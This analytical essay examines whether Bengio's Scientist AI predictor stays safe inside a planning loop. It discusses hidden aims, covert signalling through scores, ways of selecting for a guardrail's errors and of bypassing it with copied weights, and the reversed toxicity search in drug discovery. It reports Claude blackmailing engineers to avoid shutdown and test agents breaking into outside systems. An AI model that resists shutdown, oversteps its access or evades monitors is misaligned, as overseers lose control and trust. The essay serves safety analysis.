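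An oracle, an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions, is closer to the Predictor. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways to control an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Bostrom later warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, which she might not use for the common good.

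The essayist Gwern (2016) quotes this warning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and adds that operators will have strong reasons to turn tools into agents. One reason is speed. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of the process. Suppose the parcel firm's program needs one second per parcel and its clerk needs 59. Instant forecasts would make the process less than 2% faster, while removing the clerk would make it sixty times faster. The clerk may also stop being useful. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, the players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

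Gwern also argues that agents will become better at prediction, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to try. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also refrain from acting when action doesn't help, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to refrain. Gwern's reading list includes a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that specialised tools will win out economically despite the advantages of agents.

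A related objection to Scientist AI is that a system that can't run experiments will struggle to tell causes from correlations. This limitation makes learning about causes harder but not impossible, because the system's data can include the results of experiments that people have run.

The sceptics are right that an operator can still build an agent using a predictor without action outputs. But this doesn't address the designers' main worry, which was about the predictor itself.

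### Does the protection against hidden aims survive in the loop?

In an interview for the World Economic Forum, Bengio said he had focused on AI systems having goals "that we did not put in". In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that Bengio was now very confident that people could build systems without hidden goals. But Bengio didn't think a technical solution was enough. He told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" and become "a tool of domination".

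His remedy for misuse is governance. LawZero appointed a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, whose members include the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Goldman says LawZero must decide whom to work with and how to share its research. The board can influence who uses LawZero's own model, but it has no authority over another organisation that builds one from the published papers. The designers excluded misuse from the 2026 theorem, which already implied that they would depend on institutions to address it.

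Their answer to hidden aims holds up better. Suppose a bug makes the dispatcher's program choose the plan with the lowest forecast. An honest predictor still returns the same six numbers, and the bread arrives late. A predictor that wanted the bread to arrive on time would have a reason to give the best plan the lowest number. Connecting an honest predictor to a planner therefore doesn't give the predictor an aim, because it still chooses its answers for being true and not for what the planner will do with them.

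A program that classifies chess moves by quality forms an agent when combined with code that plays its choices, so some critics object that this distinction is too sharp. But the classifier would rate the moves the same way for somebody trying to lose. The aim of winning is therefore in the code that plays the moves, and the classifier does nothing to stop the operator from changing that code.

If the training fails and the predictor does have aims, the missing action outputs provide a second form of protection, even inside the loop. A predictor that can only score plans can't introduce new ones. If the parcel firm's list contains rail, road and air, dishonest forecasts can only get the parcel sent by the wrong one of these, so the harm is no worse than that of the worst plan on the list.

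This protection weakens as the list grows. Among 10,000 plans from a language model, one may serve the predictor's aims, and the predictor could give it the highest score. The protection weakens further if the proposer uses the scores to write new plans, because the predictor could signal to it through the scores. A score between 0.00 and 1.00 can take 101 values, which is about 6.7 bits of information, so 90 scores could carry about 600 bits, enough for 75 characters of text. The proposer may not respond to such a signal. But an operator who relies on the missing action outputs to contain an untrustworthy predictor is safer writing a short list herself.

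### Aims that the proposer brings

Even if the predictor is honest, a language model used as the proposer may have aims of its own, because it wasn't trained to ignore the consequences of its answers. Goldman reports Bengio's view that systems trained to optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead their users. The article's example is Anthropic's language model Claude, which in some test scenarios tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid being shut down.

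Suppose that the dispatcher gets her plans from a language model that favours the coast road. It submits six plans that all use that road, and the best has a 0.78 chance of success. If there was an inland plan with a 0.90 chance, the language model could leave it out, and honest forecasts for the six plans wouldn't reveal the omission.

The dispatcher can limit the damage by adding her own plans to the list. If her best plan has a 0.83 chance, the program will choose it over all six coast plans. As long as the forecasts are accurate, the program never chooses a plan that scores lower than her best, so by her own measure she can't end up worse off by consulting the language model. If the model also judged the plans, she would lose this guarantee, because it could underrate hers.

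But the guarantee covers only the outcomes that count in her score. Suppose one of the language model's plans has a 0.92 chance of getting the bread delivered by seven but also gives the model permanent access to the firm's booking system. If the scaffold queries the predictor only about the bread, it will select this plan. The predictor could forecast the effects of that access correctly, but only if the scaffold queried it about them. A proposer that sees the scores can also keep revising its plans until it finds one that gets selected and serves its own aims.

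The program can adopt a harmful plan even when no part of the system has a harmful aim. Suppose the parcel firm's proposer lists every plan it can generate, including "stop the operator from cancelling this booking". If cancellations are a common reason for late parcels, an honest predictor will give that plan a high probability of success, and the program will adopt it. In another passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom warns that software searching for any way to meet a success criterion may come up with a plan that starts by acquiring more computing resources and removing people who might interrupt it. He was describing a tool with a powerful search inside it. Here the search is outside the predictor, but it may find the same plans.

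An enumerator that lists only rail, road and air can't produce such a plan, but an inventive proposer can, and an accurate predictor will predict that the plan works. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI that responds to a request to prevent human suffering with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person who reads both plans will reject the first. A program that carries out the plan with the highest score has no such check unless someone writes one, and Gwern argues that operators will want to remove the person for economic reasons.

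Consequence-invariant training, if it works, still protects against aims in the predictor when it runs in a loop with a program that proposes actions, but it doesn't prevent the whole system from behaving as a misaligned agent would.

### What the operator has to supply

Even if any operator can build the loop, it may matter that she has to build it. Defenders of Scientist AI compare systems by how they were trained. A system that learned from a company's share price over several years, while taking many actions per second, would almost certainly be an agent, because training selected it for changing the world. A system whose training objective depends only on its answers is much less likely to be one. Somebody can still build an agent around the second system, but people who can choose not to are in a better position than people whose model is already an agent.

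Critics reply that it may be hard to avoid making an agent. Any regular process that turns a predictor's answers into events can give the combined system some agency, even if nobody intended that. The parcel firm might replace its clerk just to save on wages, without anyone there thinking of this as building an agent.

It is easier to see how much the operator has to supply if we compare it with what she would need for a trained agent, such as a language model that a company has already taught to use tools.

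| What she needs | With a predictor | With a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | A list, a search program or a language model | The agent writes them |
| A goal | Outcomes and values that code can score | An instruction in ordinary words |
| Observations | Code that selects records and adds them to each query | Access to the records, which the agent can search |
| Means to act | Lorries, staff, money and accounts | The same |
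| A control program | The loop and the formula | Usually comes with the agent |

The means to act are often the hardest thing for the operator to get, but she needs them whether or not the predictor has action outputs. Without action outputs, she also has to write down a goal and build the scaffold to get plans. The goal may take the most thought, since even mathematicians using AlphaEvolve had trouble stating theirs in a form that suited the search. A language model could help her write the goal as a scoring rule, but she would have to check that the rule measured what she wanted.

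The first operator may need weeks to write a scaffold, but if she publishes it, others can reuse it for a new goal with less work. The need to build a scaffold therefore protects better against careless or impulsive operators than against determined ones. Somebody who would type a single harmful request into a ready-made agent might not assemble a planner for it.

### How much does the predictor add?

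How much a predictor helps a harmful project depends on the operator's alternatives as well as on cost. Uplift is how much better she does with a tool than with the best alternative already available. She could adopt a proposer's first plan, or have the proposer write many plans and judge them itself. She could also send the plans to the predictor, or give the whole task to a trained agent.

We can compare these options using the error model for ranking plans. As before, we assume that the proposer's plans are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the operator chooses from 100 of them. With only the proposer, she gets a plan worth 0 on average. If a predictor ranks the plans with an error spread of 0.5, the top-ranked plan is worth 2.24 on average. The table shows how much of that value is uplift when her best alternative is a proposer that judges its own plans.

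| Error spread of the proposer's own judgement | Value when it judges its own plans | Value with the predictor | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.15 | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 2.24 | 1.75 |

The plans and the number of plans are the same in every row, so the uplift comes entirely from the difference in forecasting accuracy. A test that compared the predictor only with the proposer's first plan would always show a gain of 2.24, even in the top row, where the real uplift is 0.09. The proposer could have achieved most of the gain there by ranking the plans itself.

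A trained agent can reduce the uplift further. If the operator can get one whose plans are worth 2.0 on average, it becomes her best alternative in the lower three rows, and the predictor adds only 0.24 there. In the top row the uplift remains 0.09, because the self-judging proposer is better than the agent.

These values are invented, but the household chores in ALFWorld showed a similar pattern. Rules that the system learned from playing helped GPT-5.4, but forecasts from general knowledge didn't, presumably because GPT-5.4 already had most of that knowledge.

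The uplift should therefore be small where agents already forecast well, or where they can find out by trying. A coding agent can run its code and read the error messages, so it has little need for a forecast of whether the code works. The uplift should be larger where a trial is expensive or irreversible, and where the predictor knows something that agents don't. If Scientist AI works as intended, its advantage may be greatest on questions where people's writings are wrong or overconfident, because it isn't supposed to take those writings as facts.

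One of Gwern's examples suggests a limit to this advantage. A model that learned Go only from records of human games can fail badly against a strategy so poor that no human would use it, because the records contain nothing like it. An agent that has explored the game will have encountered such strategies and learned how to respond. A predictor that learns only from records may be weak on plans people have seldom tried, although general knowledge of physics or human behaviour would help with some of them.

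Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April, noted critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. If so, trained agents might already forecast as well as Scientist AI does. It would then give a harmful operator little uplift, but it would also be less useful for checking those agents.

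### Who can get a capable proposer?

An operator with a predictor still needs plans, and the companies that run the best language models could refuse to supply them or cut off her access. They can't do this if she has downloaded an open-weight model, which is a model that its developer has published for anyone with suitable computers to run.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which had been OpenAI's flagship the previous August. The uncertainty ranges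 of these two scores overlap considerably, so the two models may be equally capable.

The lag may be longer than four months for some kinds of planning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a spatial reasoning test that used photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse.

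Four or eight months is little protection for a predictor that will be in use for years. An operator can also make up for a weaker proposer by using more forecasts and a more accurate predictor, although she then depends more on the predictor. So for some tasks, the organisation that controls access to the predictor may be able to prevent more misuse than the companies that control access to the best language models.

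However, general test scores don't measure how good a model's plans are for a particular purpose. A model may write excellent software and still produce poor plans for a task that requires practical experience. The operator also needs enough computers to run the model, which can be expensive for large open-weight models.

### A precedent in drug discovery

Someone can turn a proposer and a predictor built for a good purpose towards harm, as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) showed in a test with software for designing medicines. One part of the software generated candidate molecules, and another predicted their toxicity so that the search could avoid dangerous ones. The researchers reversed this goal so that the search favoured toxicity.

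The search produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, a figure quoted in Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the result a thought experiment that had become a computational proof, and said the paper should be a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

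In the parcel formula, the researchers changed U and left Q alone. The toxicity predictor didn't propose molecules or take any action, and the search didn't require it to have a harmful aim. Its designers had built it to keep patients safe, but the predictions used to reject dangerous candidates also let the reversed search find them. An operator who obtained the forecasts behind Scientist AI's guardrail could use them in the same way.

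The count of 40,000 is weak evidence of how much real danger the search created. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, notes that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The researchers who ran the search published it as a warning and withheld the operational details. According to the review, they showed how easily such a system can be redirected and how many candidates it can then generate, but not that the candidates were toxic. The optimizer's curse is another reason for caution, because a search for high predicted toxicity will favour molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates.

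The case is also weak evidence about uplift. The researchers had experience with drug-design software, so an outsider might find the same change harder. A list of candidates doesn't supply the skills, equipment or materials a harmful project would need. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and pointed out that the world already has enough of them. If someone intent on harm already has enough known options, a longer list may not help much. But this objection wouldn't apply to a general predictor that could also forecast which of those options would work in practice, because the operator might lack exactly that information.

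Language models carry a similar risk. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can produce harmful results at much higher rates by combining models than by using any one of them, even when each model is safe by itself. To find out what a predictor adds, a developer would therefore have to test it with a proposer that anyone can download, and compare the result with what that proposer achieves when it judges its own plans.

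## Can the scoring itself be safeguarded?

A developer can't do much to stop an operator from getting plans, because she can get them from a downloaded language model, a search program or her own head. But she still needs the predictor for its forecasts, so the developer can do more against misuse by controlling which forecasts she receives. The 2026 Scientist AI design includes a guardrail that does this.

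### How the guardrail decides

The guardrail compares the risk of harm if the scaffold releases an answer with the risk if it doesn't. It measures both risks in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.9. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.1.

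Suppose the bakery's dispatcher wants to keep a rival baker's loading bay blocked all morning. She submits a plan and asks how likely it is to work. As Bengio and colleagues defined the guardrail in 2026, it would handle her question like this:

1. Before deployment, the designers name a harmful event H. Here it is "somebody deliberately blocks a competitor's loading bay".
2. The Predictor calculates its answer to her question, q, which is 0.85.
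3. It estimates the probability of H if the scaffold releases q, which is 6%.
4. It estimates the probability of H if the scaffold returns "no prediction" and treats all other questions as before, which is 2%.
5. The scaffold converts both estimates to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first. The difference is −2.75 − (−3.89) = 1.14.
6. The scaffold withholds the answer if the difference is at least α, a limit that the designers have set. If α is 0.1, the dispatcher doesn't get her number.

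In symbols, with c for the context available to the scaffold, the rule is

withhold q if logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold q)) ≥ α

If the dispatcher asks her usual question about bread in forty shops, she gets an answer, because the chance of a blocked bay is 2% either way.

The rule treats releasing an answer as an action by the scaffold, so it works on a Predictor that has no action outputs. It also works no matter who proposed the plan or whose lorries will carry it out, provided that the Predictor can forecast what will happen once the dispatcher has her number. Bengio and colleagues write that they don't intend to release the Predictor's raw answers because this could lead to misuse. However, their theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, so the guardrail is meant to help against it but isn't guaranteed to.

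The 2025 version of the guardrail withheld an answer whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. If loading bays were already 30% likely to be blocked that week for other reasons, a 5% threshold could stop every answer, including a weather forecast. The 2026 rule counts only how much an answer increases that probability. If the dispatcher could easily get the same number elsewhere, the increase would be small and the scaffold would release the answer.

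Because the rule measures the increase in log-odds, it is strict about rare harms and lenient about likely ones. An answer that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million adds 0.18 to the log-odds, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises a risk from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08, so the scaffold allows it, although it increases the probability of harm by 100,000 times as much. Designers who use this rule for a harm that is already likely would need a lower α.

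### What the guardrail depends on

The designers have to choose the right definition of harm, H. If H covers only blocked loading bays, the guardrail won't stop forecasts that help the dispatcher send the rival's customers to the wrong address. If H is "a competitor loses business", the guardrail will withhold many honest forecasts, because punctual deliveries also take customers from competitors. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and don't resolve it. They add that a definition of harm that withstood optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They consider an imperfect H good enough for their purposes, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. This is less reassuring for misuse, because an operator can use a capable proposer to generate many harmful plans that H doesn't cover.

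The guardrail can account for vague wording in a safety rule. In the version that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, it estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. For example, "blocked" could mean that no lorry can enter the bay or only that lorries have to wait. A plan that only delays the rival's lorries counts as harmful under the second reading, so the guardrail withholds more when the wording is ambiguous.

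The guardrail also needs the relevant context. The context c normally includes the background to the question and can include a history of earlier questions. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the scaffold has to supply any history. Without it, the forecast is an average over everybody who might ask the question. Suppose that H has a 1% chance without the answer and a 50% chance if a malicious person gets it. If one in a thousand people who ask is malicious, releasing the answer raises the average chance to about 1.05%. This adds 0.05 to the log-odds, so the scaffold releases the answer. If the history shows that this person belongs to a group in which one in ten is malicious, the chance rises to 5.9%. This adds 1.8 to the log-odds, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

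With the software patch, too, the engineer who wants to keep the service running and the person who wants it to fail ask the same question, so the guardrail can treat them differently only if c contains something that distinguishes them. Both may claim to be the engineer. Contextualisation should help, because the claim enters the Predictor's input as something somebody said rather than as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against manipulated inputs, but they leave adversarial queries outside their argument. Honest users also lose some privacy when more context is collected, since they have to let the scaffold record what they ask and why.

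In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In the planning loop, the guardrail has to predict what an operator and her proposer could together do with a forecast. The Predictor's data are fixed during each training run, so the Predictor may underestimate what an operator could do with a much better proposer that appears later.

Using the same Predictor to answer questions and to check the answers has an advantage. If the Predictor wrongly forecasts that a plan won't block the bay, the guardrail may release the forecast, but the forecast will steer the dispatcher away from a plan that would have worked. The guardrail therefore tends to fail on plans where the forecast is of little use to her. This advantage is lost when the Predictor is right about the plan but wrong about the person, because the guardrail then releases an accurate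 forecast to someone it should have refused, so knowledge of the context is especially important against misuse.

Errors that are rare in ordinary use may also be common among the questions of someone looking for them. Bengio and colleagues expect overconfident answers to become rare as training continues, but only on average over the questions people ask the deployed system. An operator who tries many questions and keeps those that get an answer is selecting for the guardrail's mistakes, just as a planner that picks the highest score selects for overrated plans. Conservative limits reduce this problem but also block more questions from honest users. The 2025 design would also reject questions with a contradictory or extremely improbable premise, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the premise has probability zero and can be unreliable when it is close to zero. This would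 block some unusual thought experiments from honest users.

Finally, the rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If a lorry is already on an icy bridge and the dispatcher asks whether it should turn back, giving no answer may be worse than giving a risky one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a system which takes actions needs a cautious default.

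### Risk that builds up over many answers

Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting each answer doesn't limit the total effect, because many acceptable answers could add up. They therefore define a separate allowance, A_safe, for the whole deployment. Even with an honest Predictor, the log-odds of H when the scaffold answers questions under its guardrail must be no more than A_safe above the log-odds when it never answers anything.

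Suppose that the limit α is 0.1, every answer adds 0.08 to the log-odds of H, and the chance of H starts at 0.1%. If the effects simply add up, the chance grows like this:

| Answers released | Total added to the log-odds | Chance of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.22% |
| 25 | 2 | 0.73% |
| 50 | 4 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 8 | 75% |

Each answer passes the test, but fifty answers make the harm about fifty times more likely than one answer does. This matters more for the planning loop than for somebody with a single question, because an operator usually needs many forecasts to rank plans.

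Adding up the effects of separate answers may overestimate or underestimate their combined effect. Fifty versions of the same forecast may do little more than one. The test for a single answer can also miss effects when answers can replace one another. Suppose the dispatcher could learn what she needs from either of two forecasts, and the scaffold is going to release both. Withholding only one wouldn't stop her, so each makes a difference of about zero and passes, even though together they have the full effect. Comparing the whole series with no answers at all would reveal this, but the Predictor would then have to forecast the combined effect of answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

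Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system must establish how the effects of individual answers combine. For a deployment of limited length, the designers could divide A_safe among the answers, either with a fixed limit for each or with a running budget. If A_safe were 1 and there were fifty answers, the fixed limit would be 0.02 per answer, and the scaffold would withhold every answer in the table. A running budget would let twelve of them through and withhold the thirteenth. Bengio and colleagues leave several variants to future work, including budgets that reset each episode, totals that accumulate during use, and values of α that change over time.

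Each of these has a drawback. A budget that resets ignores risk left over from earlier episodes, but without resets it will eventually run out. If all users share a budget, a few can use it up, and honest users then get no answers to questions that carry even a slight risk. Dividing an A_safe of 1 equally among a million questions would limit each to 0.000001. When the chance of H is 0.1%, this corresponds to a change of one in a billion, which is probably much smaller than the error in any real forecast. Limiting the number of queries would slow the build-up, but it would also restrict honest users who need many forecasts, and it wouldn't help when one answer is enough to cause harm.

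### Harm forecasts have two uses

The guardrail is only as good as the Predictor's forecasts of harm, so Bengio and colleagues reserve a minimum share of the training weight for questions about how releasing an answer would change the probability of H. To estimate whether releasing the answer 0.85 will lead to a blocked bay, the Predictor has to estimate whether the dispatcher's plan would block it. Training for the guardrail therefore also teaches the Predictor which plans would cause harm.

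A harmful operator could use the same forecasts to find those plans, as the reversed search did with toxicity forecasts in drug discovery. A general Predictor would have this problem for every harm its designers wanted to prevent. Improving its forecasts of harm improves both the guardrail and any harmful evaluator with access to those forecasts, while removing the relevant knowledge makes both worse.

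The two uses need different amounts of detail. A guardrail with a fixed threshold of, say, 5% depends only on whether the risk is above or below it, so it would work just as well if it received "above 5%" instead of any higher number. An operator looking for the most harmful plan could then no longer use the scores to rank the plans above 5%. But the Predictor can't be trained to give these coarser answers, because its training target is the full posterior for every question. The scaffold would have to remove the detail before the answer reaches the user.

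Designers could also make the predictor refuse all questions about actions. Honest planners would then lose the forecasts they most need, and Madapathi's experiments suggest that an operator could sometimes get around the refusal.

### What to release, and to whom

The scaffold can vary how much of the Predictor's output it releases. Along with a probability, it can release the Explainer's intermediate hypotheses as an explanation. The table compares the options for somebody who submits plans for review.

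| What the user receives | Use to a harmful operator | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and explanation | Can rank plans and may see how to improve them | Nothing |
| Probability | Can rank plans | The reasons, which would help them find mistakes |
| "Allowed" or "blocked" | Can sort plans into two groups | Any ranking within a group, and the size of the risk |
| Nothing, because the estimate stays inside the system | Can learn only from what the system does | All direct forecasts, and a way to challenge them |

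Even if the scaffold shows only verdicts and hides the numbers, it can help an operator find harmful plans. In the earlier error model, an operator who ranked 100 plans using a predictor with an error spread of 0.5 got one worth 2.24 on average, compared with 0 for a plan picked at random. Suppose that value now measures harm, and the scaffold blocks the tenth of plans with the highest predicted harm. An operator who wants the harm and picks a blocked plan at random gets 1.57 on average, which is 70% of what she would get by using the numbers. If the scaffold blocks half of all plans, her average falls to 0.71, but honest users also lose half of their plans.

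These figures apply only if she can carry out a blocked plan by her own means. If the plan needs tools that only the hosted system controls, blocking it also prevents her from carrying it out.

The same verdicts would barely help the parcel firm plan. Rail, road and air are all harmless, so all three would be allowed, and the firm still wouldn't know which to choose. Replacing every number with a verdict on harm would thus remove an honest planner's entire ranking but less than a third of a harmful operator's gain. A scaffold does better if it releases numbers for ordinary outcomes and restricts only the numbers that bear on H, which is roughly what the 2026 guardrail does.

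The remaining questions are about H itself. The rival baker, who wants to put up a barrier, may ask how likely somebody is to block his bay. The dispatcher, who wants to block it, may ask the same question. If the scaffold withheld the forecast only when the plan was likely to work, she could infer from a refusal that it was. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to withhold every answer to such questions, including the reassuring ones, unless the context showed that the rival baker was asking.

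The strictest option is to keep the estimate inside the system. The agent that Lu and Bengio propose works this way, with the surrounding software using the Predictor's estimates to decide whether an action goes ahead. For the software patch, the user would see only whether the system installed it. This suits people who want the system to do a job, but not scientists who want to know whether a hypothesis is true, and helping scientists is one of the three main uses that the 2025 paper proposes for Scientist AI. If the software asks for a revised plan, the proposer still gets some feedback, although far less than a score would give.

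A developer can also give different people access to different outputs. Auditors could see the internal estimates, which Lu and Bengio want the system to record along with its decisions and their outcomes. Engineers whose jobs have been verified could receive probabilities for their own systems, and the public could receive only forecasts about ordinary outcomes. This would reduce the burden on honest users, but the developer would have to check who people are, which replaces part of the forecasting problem with an identification problem. It would also exclude honest people who can't prove their purpose, such as a small baker with no security department.

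### Hosted predictors and copied weights

All of these options work only if users reach the Predictor through the developer's scaffold. As Bengio and colleagues define it, the Predictor always returns a probability. The guardrail, which is ordinary code that runs the Predictor and acts on the result, produces the "No prediction" output. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set in training) can run the model without the developer's code.

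| | Hosted by the developer | Copied or published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Runs on every question | Runs only if the holder wants it to |
| History of questions | The developer can keep it | The developer never sees it |
| Changes to H, α or the budget | Take effect for everyone | Don't reach existing copies |
| Cutting off a user | Possible | Impossible |

Developers of ordinary language models also train their models to refuse some requests, so part of the safeguard is in the weights. This is difficult with Scientist AI because its training target is the honest posterior for every question, and a Predictor that refused dangerous questions or deliberately answered them wrongly would depart from that target. Consequence-invariant training also forbids penalising the Predictor for the predicted effects of its answers, which rules out a penalty for answers that help harmful operators.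 This training protects against hidden aims, but it leaves a copied Predictor with fewer built-in safeguards.

Developers could instead leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. This wouldn't reward or penalise any consequences, but the Predictor would be worse at recognising those dangers when it served as a guardrail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested using a general Scientist AI to produce narrow ones whose knowledge is limited to a particular field. They proposed this for scientific research, not as a way to publish weights, but it might avoid the conflict. A developer could publish a predictor for road freight, for example, and keep the general one on its own computers. The parcel firm would lose little. Somebody who wanted forecasts across several fields would still need the hosted system, and the narrow predictor would make a poor guardrail for anything outside freight.

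Hosting protects the Predictor only if nobody steals the weights and the developer notices misuse. Lu and Bengio recount incidents showing that leading companies can be slow to notice. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw unauthorised communication between AI agents under test but didn't recognise its significance. The wider investigation began only after security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, when the agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own test agents only when it reviewed old records. These incidents are indirect evidence, because they were failures to supervise agents rather than thefts of weights or misuse of a predictor. But a hosted guardrail would rely on similar records for context, and it would do little good if nobody connected the warning signs.

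A hosted guardrail also doesn't restrain the developer hosting it, who chooses H and α, holds the history of everybody's questions and can query the Predictor without the scaffold. One of Bengio and colleagues' examples of a harmful event is somebody, possibly an outsider, gaining too much money, computing power or political influence. A guardrail with that H could in principle refuse to help a customer gain such power, but a developer that wanted it could switch the guardrail off. Publishing the weights would end the developer's monopoly on unguarded use, but only by letting everyone else bypass the guardrail too.

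### Protection outside the predictor

Some safeguards work wherever the forecasts come from. If the booking system for the gym class had checked who was cancelling a reservation, it would have blocked the other customer's removal, whether the plan came from a language model, a copied predictor or the agent's user. Lu and Bengio list weak authentication and authorisation among the causes of the incidents they describe, and recommend several partly independent layers of control, of which the Predictor is only one.

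Such checks limit what the operator can do instead of what she can forecast, so they still work after somebody has copied the weights. They protect only the systems whose owners have installed them. The rival baker can put a barrier across his loading bay, but he can't protect the public road leading to it, and an operator with good forecasts will tend to find plans that use whatever is unprotected.

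Bengio and colleagues stressed in 2025 that technical measures alone are not enough. They also called for laws, regulatory frameworks, legal incentives and international treaties. They expected regulations and treaties to reduce the danger from hostile actors but not remove it, and gave this as a reason society might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it.
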